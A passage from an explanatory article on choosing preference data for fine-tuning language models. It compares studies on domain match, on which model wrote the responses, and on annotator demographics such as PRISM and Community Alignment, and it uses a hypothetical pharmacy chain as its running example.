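With Reddit data, Llama's win rate on news ranged from 35% to 59% across five methods (fine-tuning alone, DPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO). Pseudo-labels raised that range to between 78% and 84%, so changing the data mattered more than changing the method. On cooking questions, DPO's win rate also rose, from 61.5% to 75.5%. But the method could still matter. Fine-tuning OLMo on the larger model's safe responses brought its safety score on violence to 95.6%, and adding DPO on the same data cut it to 63.1%.

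The improvement on news could have come from the larger model's better writing or from the fact that its examples were about news. To separate the two, the researchers had the larger model write summaries of the Reddit posts as well:

| Data for fine-tuning and DPO | Win rate on news |
|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 58.1% |
| Larger model's summaries of Reddit posts | 62.9% |
| Larger model's summaries of news | 78.5% |

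About three-quarters of the 20-point improvement came from using the right domain. DPO still reached 77.1% with only a tenth of the synthetic news pairs, and the other methods that learn from a fixed dataset did slightly better with that tenth than with the full set.

Preference learning may not explain much of this result. Simply imitating the larger model's summaries gave a win rate of 83.4%, higher than DPO's. The test also favoured the method, because the judge compared its outputs with the same kind of human summaries that served as rejected responses in training. The larger model also applies its own standard unless instructed otherwise, so the pharmacy chain would get responses that ask which tablets a customer takes only if it told the larger model to ask.

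Pseudo-labelling also made the summaries much more alike. The researchers generated 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles and calculated a diversity score by subtracting the summaries' average similarity in meaning from one. The score was 0.46 after fine-tuning on Reddit data, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit preferences, and 0.07 after DPO on pseudo-labels, but 0.25 after GRPO with pseudo-labels. About 10% of the summaries from the pseudo-labelled DPO model followed a template beginning "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human summaries. The larger model used the template at almost the same rate, so the smaller one had evidently copied it. Giving the same answer every time may benefit a help line, but it would make a tool for writing fiction or advertisements less useful.

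### When "helpful" means different things

Public datasets with the same label, such as "helpful", often apply different standards. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used three helpfulness datasets (HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and the helpful part of HH-RLHF) and three harmlessness datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmless part of HH-RLHF, and RAIL, which rates responses on several responsible-AI criteria). They trained each reward model on one dataset, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category.

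They were mainly interested in weak-to-strong training, in which a small reward model (one to two billion parameters) labels pairs for a larger one (eight billion). They wanted to know whether the larger model would outperform the smaller one on unfamiliar datasets as well as on the one it had trained on.

Learned preferences sometimes did not carry over. A Llama model trained on the harmless part of HH-RLHF beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that data but only matched it on RAIL. Overall, though, the results are better than the paper's title suggests. With the plain version of the method, the larger models beat their teachers in 22 of 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets. Their average lead was 2.4 points, twice their lead on the datasets they had trained on.

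For a developer deciding whether to reuse data, the more useful figures come from the reward models that Le and colleagues trained on the original labels as a benchmark. The table gives the accuracy of the Llama 8B versions:

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on HH-RLHF helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| HH-RLHF helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
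| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

On HH-RLHF, the reward model trained on HelpSteer3 beat guessing by only about half as much as the one trained on HH-RLHF itself. Across the Llama and Qwen models, using a different helpfulness dataset lowered scores by an average of 8.4 points.

For harmlessness, training on one dataset and testing on another lowered scores by only 2.0 points on average, and sometimes raised them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Llama model trained on that dataset scored 89.3%, while those trained on HH-RLHF and RAIL scored 92.6% and 96.5%. This may be because annotators on different projects agree more about which of two responses is safer than about which is more helpful.

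The experiment can't show how much of the loss came from a change of standard because, as Le and colleagues acknowledge, several other things changed at the same time. HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long as those in HH-RLHF, and its preferred responses are about seven times as long. Different models wrote the responses, and the training sets ranged from about 4,000 to 58,000 pairs.

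One proposed remedy is a penalty that keeps the larger model's internal representations close to those it had before training. On unfamiliar datasets, the penalty reduced the average shortfall relative to training on the right dataset from 6.4 points to 5.5. Even models trained on the original labels fell short by 5.2 points. Better training can therefore recover most of the performance lost to weak labels, but little of the loss from using the wrong dataset.

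### Counselling: an equal comparison

In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) ran one of the few experiments that compare specialist and general preferences with everything else held equal. Experts in social work and psychiatry wrote seven principles for a good reply to a client, such as showing empathy, encouraging self-exploration and supporting the client's autonomy. Twenty language models wrote the replies, and GPT-4o rated them on each principle. The researchers then paired replies whose average ratings differed by at least one point out of five.

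Two professional therapists checked 200 of these pairs. They agreed with each other on 87% of them, and one agreed with GPT-4o's label on 92% and the other on 85%. Each therapist received a flat $1,500 for all their work on the project, so tailoring the standard cost far less than it would have cost to have experts label all 34,000 training pairs.

The researchers then trained Llama 8B reward models on 10,000 pairs from each source:

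| Training pairs | Counselling | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 counselling | 96.3% | 74.5% |
| 10,000 general, from HelpSteer2 | 85.5% | 88.8% |
| 5,000 of each | 95.8% | 89.6% |

The counselling data raised the score on counselling by 11 points and lowered the score on general tasks by 14. However, GPT-4o labelled both the training and test pairs using the same principles, so the 96.3% score measures agreement with GPT-4o. The 11-point gain might have been smaller if therapists had labelled the test pairs.

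The choice of general data made an even bigger difference. Skywork's public reward model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 57.9% on the counselling test, while Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 80.1% when the researchers asked it which reply was better. Skywork's team had selected its data for maths, code and general chat. HelpSteer2, by contrast, carried over fairly well.

### Law: specialist data that barely helped

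Preference data from a specialist field doesn't always work better than general preference data. In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,331 answer pairs on Chinese law, and people with legal training verified which answer in each pair was better. They also collected 39,000 legal training pairs, mostly from judicial exams, and had GPT-5.2 label them by comparing each answer with a reference answer. They trained two kinds of reward model from Qwen3-8B. The scalar kind outputs a number, like the reward models described so far, and the generative kind writes out its reasoning before choosing an answer.

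| Judge built on Qwen3-8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 75.7% |
| No extra training, but given the reference answer | 82.3% |
| Scalar, 6,000 legal pairs | 68.4% |
| Scalar, 39,000 legal pairs | 73.0% |
| Generative, 6,000 legal pairs | 76.2% |
| Generative, 39,000 legal pairs | 79.0% |
| Scalar, Skywork's general data | 78.1% |

With 1,331 pairs, each score has a margin of error of a little over two points. The scalar model trained on Skywork's general data was clearly better than the one trained on legal data. All of these judges share a base model, but Skywork's second collection contains 26 million pairs, hundreds of times as many as the legal set. The comparison therefore shows that a huge general dataset can beat a much smaller specialist one, but it doesn't show that general pairs would be better if the datasets were the same size.

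The base model also mattered, because a weak judge learned from the legal pairs while a stronger one mostly did not. The older Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.8% untrained. A scalar model built on it scored 73.0% after training on 6,000 legal pairs, and 72.6% when the other 33,000 pairs were added.

Giving Qwen3-8B the reference answer helped it more than any of the training did. A legal question often has one correct answer, so a model mainly needs that answer to judge responses well. The pharmacy chain could similarly give its judge model the official guidance on each medicine.

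What the judge had to check seems to have affected its score more than the length of the question. The judge trained on Skywork's general data scored 84.1% on legal analysis questions and 77.1% on legal knowledge questions, even though the analysis questions were more than five times as long. It did worst, at 70.6%, on tasks such as extracting a timeline from a case file, which were only slightly longer than the analysis questions.

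### Creative writing, medicine and code

Creative writing is the clearest case of a task that calls for a different standard of judgment. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a test of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. Both texts in each pair are grammatical, factually accurate and about the same length, so only their literary quality differs. Standard reward models did little better than guessing on this test, although such models reach 95% on RewardBench.

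Training on readers' preferences can help a model judge stories. *LitBench* (2025) reports that a Llama 8B reward model trained on its story comparisons agreed with people 78% of the time, more often than language models without that training. The dataset has 43,827 labelled pairs, according to *StoryAlign* (2026), but the labels come from online votes. The comparison was also with models that lacked this training, so it doesn't show how the same Llama model would have done if trained on 43,827 general preference pairs.

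The evidence from medicine is less direct. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) reports a blind test in which medical experts compared answers to 669 health questions from Reddit, written by specialised medical models and general models of similar size. The experts chose each kind of model about equally often. Preference data was only one part of the medical models' training, so the result is weak evidence about the value of medical preferences in particular.

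Djuhera and colleagues found that specialised data brought only narrow gains in code. The standard for good code can also vary within the field. NVIDIA's annotators valued readability, for example, while one benchmark checks only whether a program works.

### Telling the two problems apart

In these experiments, a new subject or a longer question did little harm by itself. Losses were larger when the standard for a good answer changed, as it did between correct prose and good fiction, or between a helpful chatbot reply and a good reply to a counselling client. A changed standard probably also explains the losses between datasets labelled "helpful", although their prompts and responses differed too. News summaries fall in between, since a good summary of any text must be accurate and include the main points.

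The pharmacy chain could test whether its standard differs from a public dataset's by having two pharmacists independently relabel 200 of the dataset's medical pairs under the chain's rules. The prompts and responses stay the same, so only the standard and the annotators differ. If the pharmacists agree with each other on 80% of the pairs and with the public labels on 78%, the two standards are close, and the chain mainly needs prompts that resemble its customers' questions. If they agree with the public labels on only 60%, more pairs from that dataset won't help.

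## Does it matter which model wrote the responses being compared?

A public dataset can match an application's questions and its standard for a good answer, yet compare responses unlike those of the model being trained. In UltraFeedback, for example, the responses come from models that date from 2023 or earlier. If those responses rarely contain the kinds of mistakes that today's model makes, a reward model trained on them has few examples from which to learn how bad those mistakes are.

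Suppose the pharmacy chain's new model often quotes official guidance next to the wrong dose. The older models behind a public dataset seldom quoted guidance, so only 1% of its comparisons involve an answer like this, and a reward model trained on the dataset misjudges 40% of them. On pairs held back from the dataset, these mistakes add 0.01 × 0.40, or 0.4 percentage points, to the error rate, which is too little to notice. But if the chain's model writes such answers 30% of the time, the mistakes add 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 points. With an error rate of 20% on everything else, the reward model's total error is 20.2% on the held-back pairs and 26% on the responses it has to score.

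Reinforcement learning can make this worse. If most of the misjudgments favour the misquoted guidance, training rewards the habit and the 30% share grows. Fresh data can correct this with far fewer pairs. Each pair contains two responses, so 1,000 pairs from the chain's current model would include about 600 of the troublesome answers, as many as about 60,000 pairs from the public dataset.

DPO has no reward model to mislead, but it has a similar blind spot. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out which policy would minimise the DPO loss if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt were independent of each other:

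$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_w$ is how often a response appears among the chosen ones and $\pi_l$ is how often it appears among the rejected ones. A response that appears in neither group has no ratio, so the data doesn't directly indicate whether it should become more or less likely. In a real network, training on one answer about a dose also changes the probability of other answers, possibly in the wrong direction.

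Older responses sometimes lack the necessary form. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from Ai2, some of which write out long reasoning before they answer. UltraFeedback's method needs responses from a varied pool of models, but few available open models showed their reasoning, so Ai2 had to build its pairs another way.

### Llama 2

Llama 2 is the best-documented case of a developer using both tailored and public preference data. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected itself and 1.5 million from public datasets. More than two-thirds of the public comparisons came from Stack Exchange, and most of the rest came from OpenAI's summarization data and Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

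Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, compared responses from two versions of the model, and marked how much better their choice was. They delivered 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the chat model's responses change, so they gathered pairs from the latest version before each new round of training. The average response grew from 159 tokens (words or parts of words) in the first batch to 259 in the last, compared with 88 in the helpful part of HH-RLHF.

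Meta used the public data to get its reward models started while its own first batches came in. The reward models would have to judge only Llama 2's responses, but the team saw no harm from the public pairs and kept them, hoping they would help the reward models generalise and make them harder to exploit. The helpfulness reward model learned from all of Meta's helpfulness data, combined with equal parts of Meta's safety data and the public datasets. The safety reward model learned mainly from Meta's safety data and the harmless part of HH-RLHF, with 10% helpfulness data from both Meta and public sources. Touvron and colleagues give no scores for a reward model trained without the public data, so their account is evidence that the data did no visible harm, but not that it helped.

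For supervised fine-tuning, however, Meta set aside millions of public examples from other sources, used 27,540 of its own, and saw notably better results. A likely reason for the difference is that a fine-tuned model copies the faults of the answers it imitates, whereas a reward model can learn from two mediocre answers as long as one is better.

The table shows how often several judges agreed with the labels in different test sets:

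| Judge | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | HH-RLHF helpful | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL (public) | 52.8% | 43.8% | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| Open Assistant (public) | 53.8% | 53.4% | 67.7% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4 with a written instruction | 58.6% | 58.1% | – | – |
| Meta's safety reward model | 56.2% | 64.5% | 55.4% | 65.2% |
| Meta's helpfulness reward model | 63.2% | 62.8% | 72.0% | 80.0% |

On Meta's helpfulness pairs, Meta's reward model scored about ten points higher than the two public ones, which did little better than guessing. The tailored data may not account for all of this lead, because the models also differed in size. Meta built its own from Llama 2 chat models of up to 70 billion parameters, while SteamSHP-XL has about 3 billion and the Open Assistant model less than half a billion. GPT-4 was not trained on Meta's labels, yet its score was about two-thirds of the way from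 guessing to Meta's. A stronger base model might therefore have closed much of the gap without tailored data. The test labels also followed Meta's own guidelines, so part of the lead reflects a shared labeling standard rather than familiarity with Llama 2's responses.

Even 63.2% looks low for a reward model trained on so much tailored data. Its accuracy was 80.7% when annotators called one response significantly better, and 54.7% when they called the difference negligible or were unsure. The second kind of pair became much more common as Llama 2 improved, because annotators were increasingly choosing between two good answers. Data from the newest model is relevant, but as the model improves, each comparison becomes harder to label and the reward model learns less from it.

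Relying only on the newest responses had another drawback. Meta also trained its chat model on the best of its own sampled responses. At first it took these only from the previous version, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions largely fixed the problem, though Touvron and colleagues give no figures for this either.

### The reward model's own origins

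A developer that reuses public data can also download a finished reward model instead of training one. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. In most of their benchmark, a harder successor to RewardBench, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model, the fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B, with proximal policy optimization. They measured the results on nine tasks, on which the language model averaged 54.1 before this training.

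| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Language model after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu 3, trained on the Tulu 3 mix (three also on Skywork's pairs) | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Two built from Tulu 3, trained only on Skywork's pairs | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Three built from Tulu 3, trained on deliberately reversed labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

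The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but among the rest, a higher score didn't mean a better language model. Of the first nine reward models, the one that produced the best language model scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. The three with the highest benchmark scores overall, all built from Llama, barely improved the language model. With one of them, the language model averaged 56.4, the same as with a reward model trained on reversed labels.

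This finding is about the network used as the reward model, not the preference data. One of the Llama-based reward models was trained on the same Tulu 3 mix, with the same settings, as two of the Tulu-based ones. It led to an average of 56.4, while they led to 59.5 and 60.3. The response pairs, and the models that wrote them, were the same, so the difference came from the network trained on them. The two networks, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B, share a base model and differ only in their later training.

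The result for Skywork's pairs is harder to interpret. Malik and colleagues attribute it to unfamiliar prompts, since they used prompts from the Tulu 3 mix for the reinforcement learning. But only the Tulu 3 mix includes responses from the model they were training, and the two datasets also differ in size and labelling. Reward models trained on both datasets did about as well as those trained on only the Tulu 3 mix.

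The mismatch did no harm when the reward models only chose among finished responses. Given 16 responses to each question, the Llama-based reward models picked better responses than any of the Tulu-based models did. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark scores and success at this task was 0.87. The mismatch did harm only when a language model was trained against the reward model's scores, perhaps because training exposes weaknesses that choosing among 16 responses does not.

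Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a successful reward model instead of downloading the model. The pharmacy chain would then use the public pairs to train a reward model, starting from its own fine-tuned model. These experiments are stronger evidence against reusing finished reward models than against reusing data. However, they cover only one starting language model, and differences of less than a point between runs probably mean little.

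### The same prompts with different responses

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* compares UltraFeedback's responses with the trained model's own, keeping the prompts and the labeller the same for a fair test. It scores the results by win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with a reference answer and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers.

| Model | Before DPO | Public responses | Its own responses |
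|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B (fine-tuned only) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Llama gained three times as much from its own responses as from the public ones, while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from the public ones as from its own. The other three models were so weak at this task that differences of a point or two could be chance, but the public responses gave better results for all three.

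According to the paper, a weak model first needs variety, which UltraFeedback provides because its responses come from many models. The weak model's own responses are seldom good, so comparing two of them teaches it little about what a good one looks like. Once it has learned the basics, it benefits more from refining responses at its own level. Zephyr's results fit this account. After a first round of training on public responses, it reached 33.3% with a second round on its own responses, but only 23.8% with a second round on more public data. It reached only 19.2% when both rounds used its own responses.

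The researchers also tried a third source, responses written by Llama 3 8B Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, these were no more useful to Zephyr than its own responses. In the second, they raised its win rate by 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for its own responses and 3.0 for UltraFeedback's. Another model's responses therefore gave Zephyr about two-thirds of the benefit of its own, provided they were good enough.

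Other experiments favour on-policy data, usually as only part of the dataset. For *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2 compared three datasets with the same prompts. In the first, other models wrote all the responses. In the second, the model being trained wrote one response in every pair. The third mixed both kinds of pair so that each model contributed equally. Including the trained model's own responses raised the average score.

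A small share of responses from the model being trained may be enough. Pan and colleagues used such responses to replace some of the rejected ones in UltraFeedback pairs. When the chosen responses were good, a 10% share raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share did no better. When the chosen responses were poor, a 10% share raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. With good chosen responses, however, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, fell by about two points.

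The strongest claim for on-policy data comes from *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses. When it trained on responses from the smaller aya-3B, its gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often close to zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* concludes that the source of the responses matters rather than their quality, noting that aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses. But a 9B model may have less to learn from a 3B model's responses. A test with responses from a larger model would separate the two explanations better.

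An older experiment found almost no effect. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained the fine-tuned Tulu 2 model on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs at a time, with responses from strong, middling or weak models. Its average score rose from 56.8 to 57.3 with the strong models' responses, 58.1 with the middling and 57.5 with the weak. Varying the source of the prompts produced a wider range, from 56.7 to 58.9, although those sets also differed in size. Gains this small leave little room for differences to show. Old responses can still improve a model, though, and training on all 61,000 pairs raised the average to 61.0.

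### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

Olmo 3's developers built many of their preference pairs without any response from the model in training, and without asking anyone which response was better. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response to every prompt and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. *Olmo 3* reports average scores on ten benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter development model:

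| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.3 |
| Further fine-tuning on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| DPO on the chosen and rejected responses | 72.9 |

Imitating the larger model's responses made the model worse at every task, probably because it had already learned from better examples. Contrasting them with the small model's responses made it better, especially at maths and programming, although its score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. The experiment shows that responses from other models can work well in comparisons even when imitating them makes a model worse.

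Newer responses did not help by themselves. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, Ai2 first tried updating the UltraFeedback method with a newer judge and newer response models. The resulting dataset was no better than the preference dataset from the previous generation, OLMo 2, and sometimes worse. The team suspected that nearly all the new responses were good, which left little difference between the chosen and rejected ones. It then found that it was critical to always include a response from a weaker model and to use the worst response as the rejected one.

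*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which introduced the method, likewise found that a larger quality gap between the two responses predicted a better model after training, up to a plateau. Pan and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. Widening the gap by using worse rejected responses, with the chosen ones unchanged, raised the win rate by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, while using better chosen responses with a similar gap raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

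The starting models probably explain much of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues' model gained almost as much from imitating the best responses as from a form of DPO that used them, so those responses were better than its own. Olmo 3 had nothing left to gain by imitation, so the only useful part of the data was the contrast between the two responses in each pair. A developer with a weak model should therefore look for a public dataset with excellent chosen responses. If the model already writes better responses than those in the dataset, the contrast within each pair matters more.

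Using the same two models for every pair has a hidden danger, which Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out for features of style. If a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, a rule that looks only at that feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

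The pharmacy chain could easily fall into this trap by using its pharmacists' past replies as the chosen responses and its model's drafts as the rejected ones. If 90% of the pharmacists' replies end with the branch's phone number and 10% of the drafts do, looking for a phone number gives the right answer 90% of the time. The model could learn to add phone numbers and little else, and more data of the same kind would reinforce that habit. Having the pharmacists compare drafts from several models, so that each model's drafts are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, would make this shortcut less reliable.

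Curci and colleagues found that preference data worked less well when a single pair of models wrote all the responses. The original dataset, made for the small OLMo 2 1B, contained responses from many models, ranked by a judge model. Training on it raised OLMo 2's average score by 4.8 points. When they kept the prompts but had one larger and one smaller model write every pair of responses, the score fell by an average of 0.1 points across several such pairs of models. Six other language models also did better with the original data.

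The original dataset used a judge as well as more models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model variety. But adding more models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the language models tested. These results are hard to reconcile with Olmo 3's success. Olmo 3's developers tuned the amount of data, and for their chat model they limited the difference in length between the two responses and added pairs that a judge had ranked. Those precautions may have mattered more than they seemed to at the time.

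### Whose responses to use

A developer can estimate in advance whether its model would gain more from its own responses than from those in a public dataset. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* proposes a measure in which the model writes two responses to each of the dataset's prompts, and a judge compares each of them with both public responses. PairRM, as the judge, preferred Llama's responses in 62% of comparisons, Zephyr's in 40%, and those of the other three models in 22% to 35%. Llama was the only one of the five to gain more from its own responses than from the public ones in the first round.

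The measure can be wrong. After one round of training on its own responses, Zephyr won 58% of the comparisons but still gained more from the public data (8.5 points versus 5.5). When the result is close to 50%, it is therefore worth trying both kinds of data on a small scale.

If the pharmacy chain starts from a recent model, that model's responses will probably win easily against those in a dataset from 2023, so the chain should have it answer the public prompts again. The chain would then have to decide who should label the new responses. Two hundred medical prompts from a public dataset would give 800 comparisons, which would take its pharmacists 133 hours at ten minutes each. A judge model applying the chain's rules would cost about $8 to $16 at the synthetic prices given earlier, and the pharmacists could check a sample of its decisions.

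## Whose preferences does each kind of data record?

New responses need labels, and the labels depend on who gives them. The people behind several well-known preference datasets were few, and they didn't resemble the general public. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, gathered what earlier projects had reported about their annotators and set it beside their own dataset, PRISM:

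| Data | People surveyed | Aged 55 or over | With a degree | Where they lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, main contributors | 28 | 0% | 71% | All in the US |
| InstructGPT | 19 | 5% | 89% | 22% Philippines, 22% Bangladesh, 17% US |
| OpenAI TL;DR | 21 | 10% (50 or over) | 85% | 60% US |
| Anthropic red-teaming | 115 | 16% | 64% | All in the US |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 20% | 59% | 26% US, 23% UK |

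The 28 people in the first row supplied more than 80% of the feedback for HH-RLHF, and none of them was 55 or older. A pharmacy chain has many customers in their seventies who take several medicines, so this dataset is poor evidence of which answers they would prefer. Nobody could fill in such a row for Chatbot Arena, whose votes come without the voters' ages or backgrounds, or for UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4.

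### How the mix changes the winner

Suppose two groups of people compare the same two responses. Group A prefers response 1 with probability 0.9, and group B prefers it with probability 0.2. If a share $a$ of the labels comes from group A, the chance that a label favours response 1 is

$$P = 0.9a + 0.2(1-a) = 0.2 + 0.7a$$

In a dataset that is 70% group A, response 1 wins 69% of the comparisons, but it would win only 41% among the users of an application that is 30% group A. The preferred response changes even though everyone answered sincerely. In this example, response 1 wins most comparisons when group A's share is above about 43%, so the dataset's share doesn't have to match the application's exactly, but both have to be above that threshold or both below it.

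A reward model trained on the dataset would score response 1 higher by 0.8, as in the earlier Bradley-Terry example. With labels from the application's own users, response 2 would score higher by 0.36.

Even data that mixes the groups in the right proportions produces a compromise between them. Giving every user response 2 would match 59% of their choices. If the application could tell the groups apart and give each its favourite response, it would match 83% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8).

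### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to show who holds which preferences. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 English speakers on Prolific, who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. The UK and US samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, the team set quotas for each country, because Prolific's workers outside the UK and US are mostly in Europe and North America.

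Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a language model. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately gave no guidance on what makes an answer good. They collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, each linked to a profile of the person who rated it.

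The choice of participants affected the models' rankings. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among people from the US, and Mistral 7B rose seven among people from Africa. Some of this is noise, since random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings, and only 118 participants were born in Africa.

In a simulation, panels of participants chose one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. For the US sample as a whole, panels of 100 white Americans chose at least as well as representative panels of the same size, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction would miss this. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer, compared with 25%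 for a model picked at random.

PRISM records the preferences of English-speaking people who do paid tasks online. About 65% of the participants were white, and nearly all of those living in Africa were in South Africa. Participants wrote their own opening messages, so two people seldom rated the same answers. If older participants rate a model lower than younger ones do, they may want different answers or may have asked harder questions.

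### One word, several standards

The participants' own words show disagreements that demographic categories miss. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what all 1,500 participants wrote when asked in PRISM's survey to instruct a model how to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

Most people who asked for truthfulness used only words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who explained what they meant differed. Some wanted the model to present every side and let them decide, while others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts. A few wanted facts even when they were unpopular. If a customer asks whether garlic capsules lower blood pressure, one response might quote official guidance and another might give the claims for and against. Two annotators could choose different responses,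 each believing theirs was more truthful.

Other requests contradicted each other. Of the 15% who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% were in favour and 23% against. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than others to ask for a friendly, supportive model, and people with graduate degrees were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale present these demographic differences as exploratory.

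They conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture such varied wishes, which is plausible, but they didn't train one to test this. The 49% figure also doesn't show how many people hold conflicting definitions of truth, since most never said what they meant by it. The answers are brief, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Still, the analysis gives a developer reason to doubt that people who match its users in age and gender will also share their standards.

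### Community Alignment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project at Meta that began with a survey. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose from four responses to each, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. One set might include a response that leaned on faith and tradition, a secular response, and one that balanced the two. Other sets contrasted individual self-expression with economic and physical security, which the researchers call survival values.

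People within each country disagreed widely, but the countries differed little from one another on these prompts. A developer that adds annotators from more countries may therefore gain less variety than it expects. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models leaned toward secular and self-expression values, and their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

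The similarity among model responses limits what annotators can express, whoever they are. When models generated four responses independently, only 15% of the sets included a response expressing traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

To measure the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and prepared three sets of responses. A judge model, GPT-4o, labelled each set by choosing whichever response better expressed a given value. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B, after fine-tuning and DPO on these labels, beat the original model at expressing that value:

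| Value | One model, independent responses | PRISM's responses from 21 models | One model asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

The labels followed the same rule in all three columns, so the difference came from the responses. Using 21 models helped far less than prompting one model for varied responses. Real annotators are less consistent than a judge applying one value, so their preferences would probably be harder to learn. If all of the pharmacy chain's drafts end by sending the customer to a doctor, the chain can't learn from the labels that some customers would rather have a direct answer.

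Meta then collected Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Meta told annotators to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. The researchers excluded health from the prompts they supplied, so the dataset contains medical questions only where annotators raised the subject themselves.

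Meta wanted the annotators to match each country's users of generative AI in age, gender, ethnicity and education, and gave its vendor targets. The vendor paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour but still missed the targets. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and they made up only 4% to 12% of annotators, depending on the country. Education was the hardest to balance, partly because everyone had to read the instructions in English. Only 8% of the US annotators had no education beyond secondary school.

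These figures include a second round of recruitment aimed at groups missing from the first. The team also selected a subset of 2,215 people that comes within ten percentage points of its targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it by education as well. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

### Reweighting

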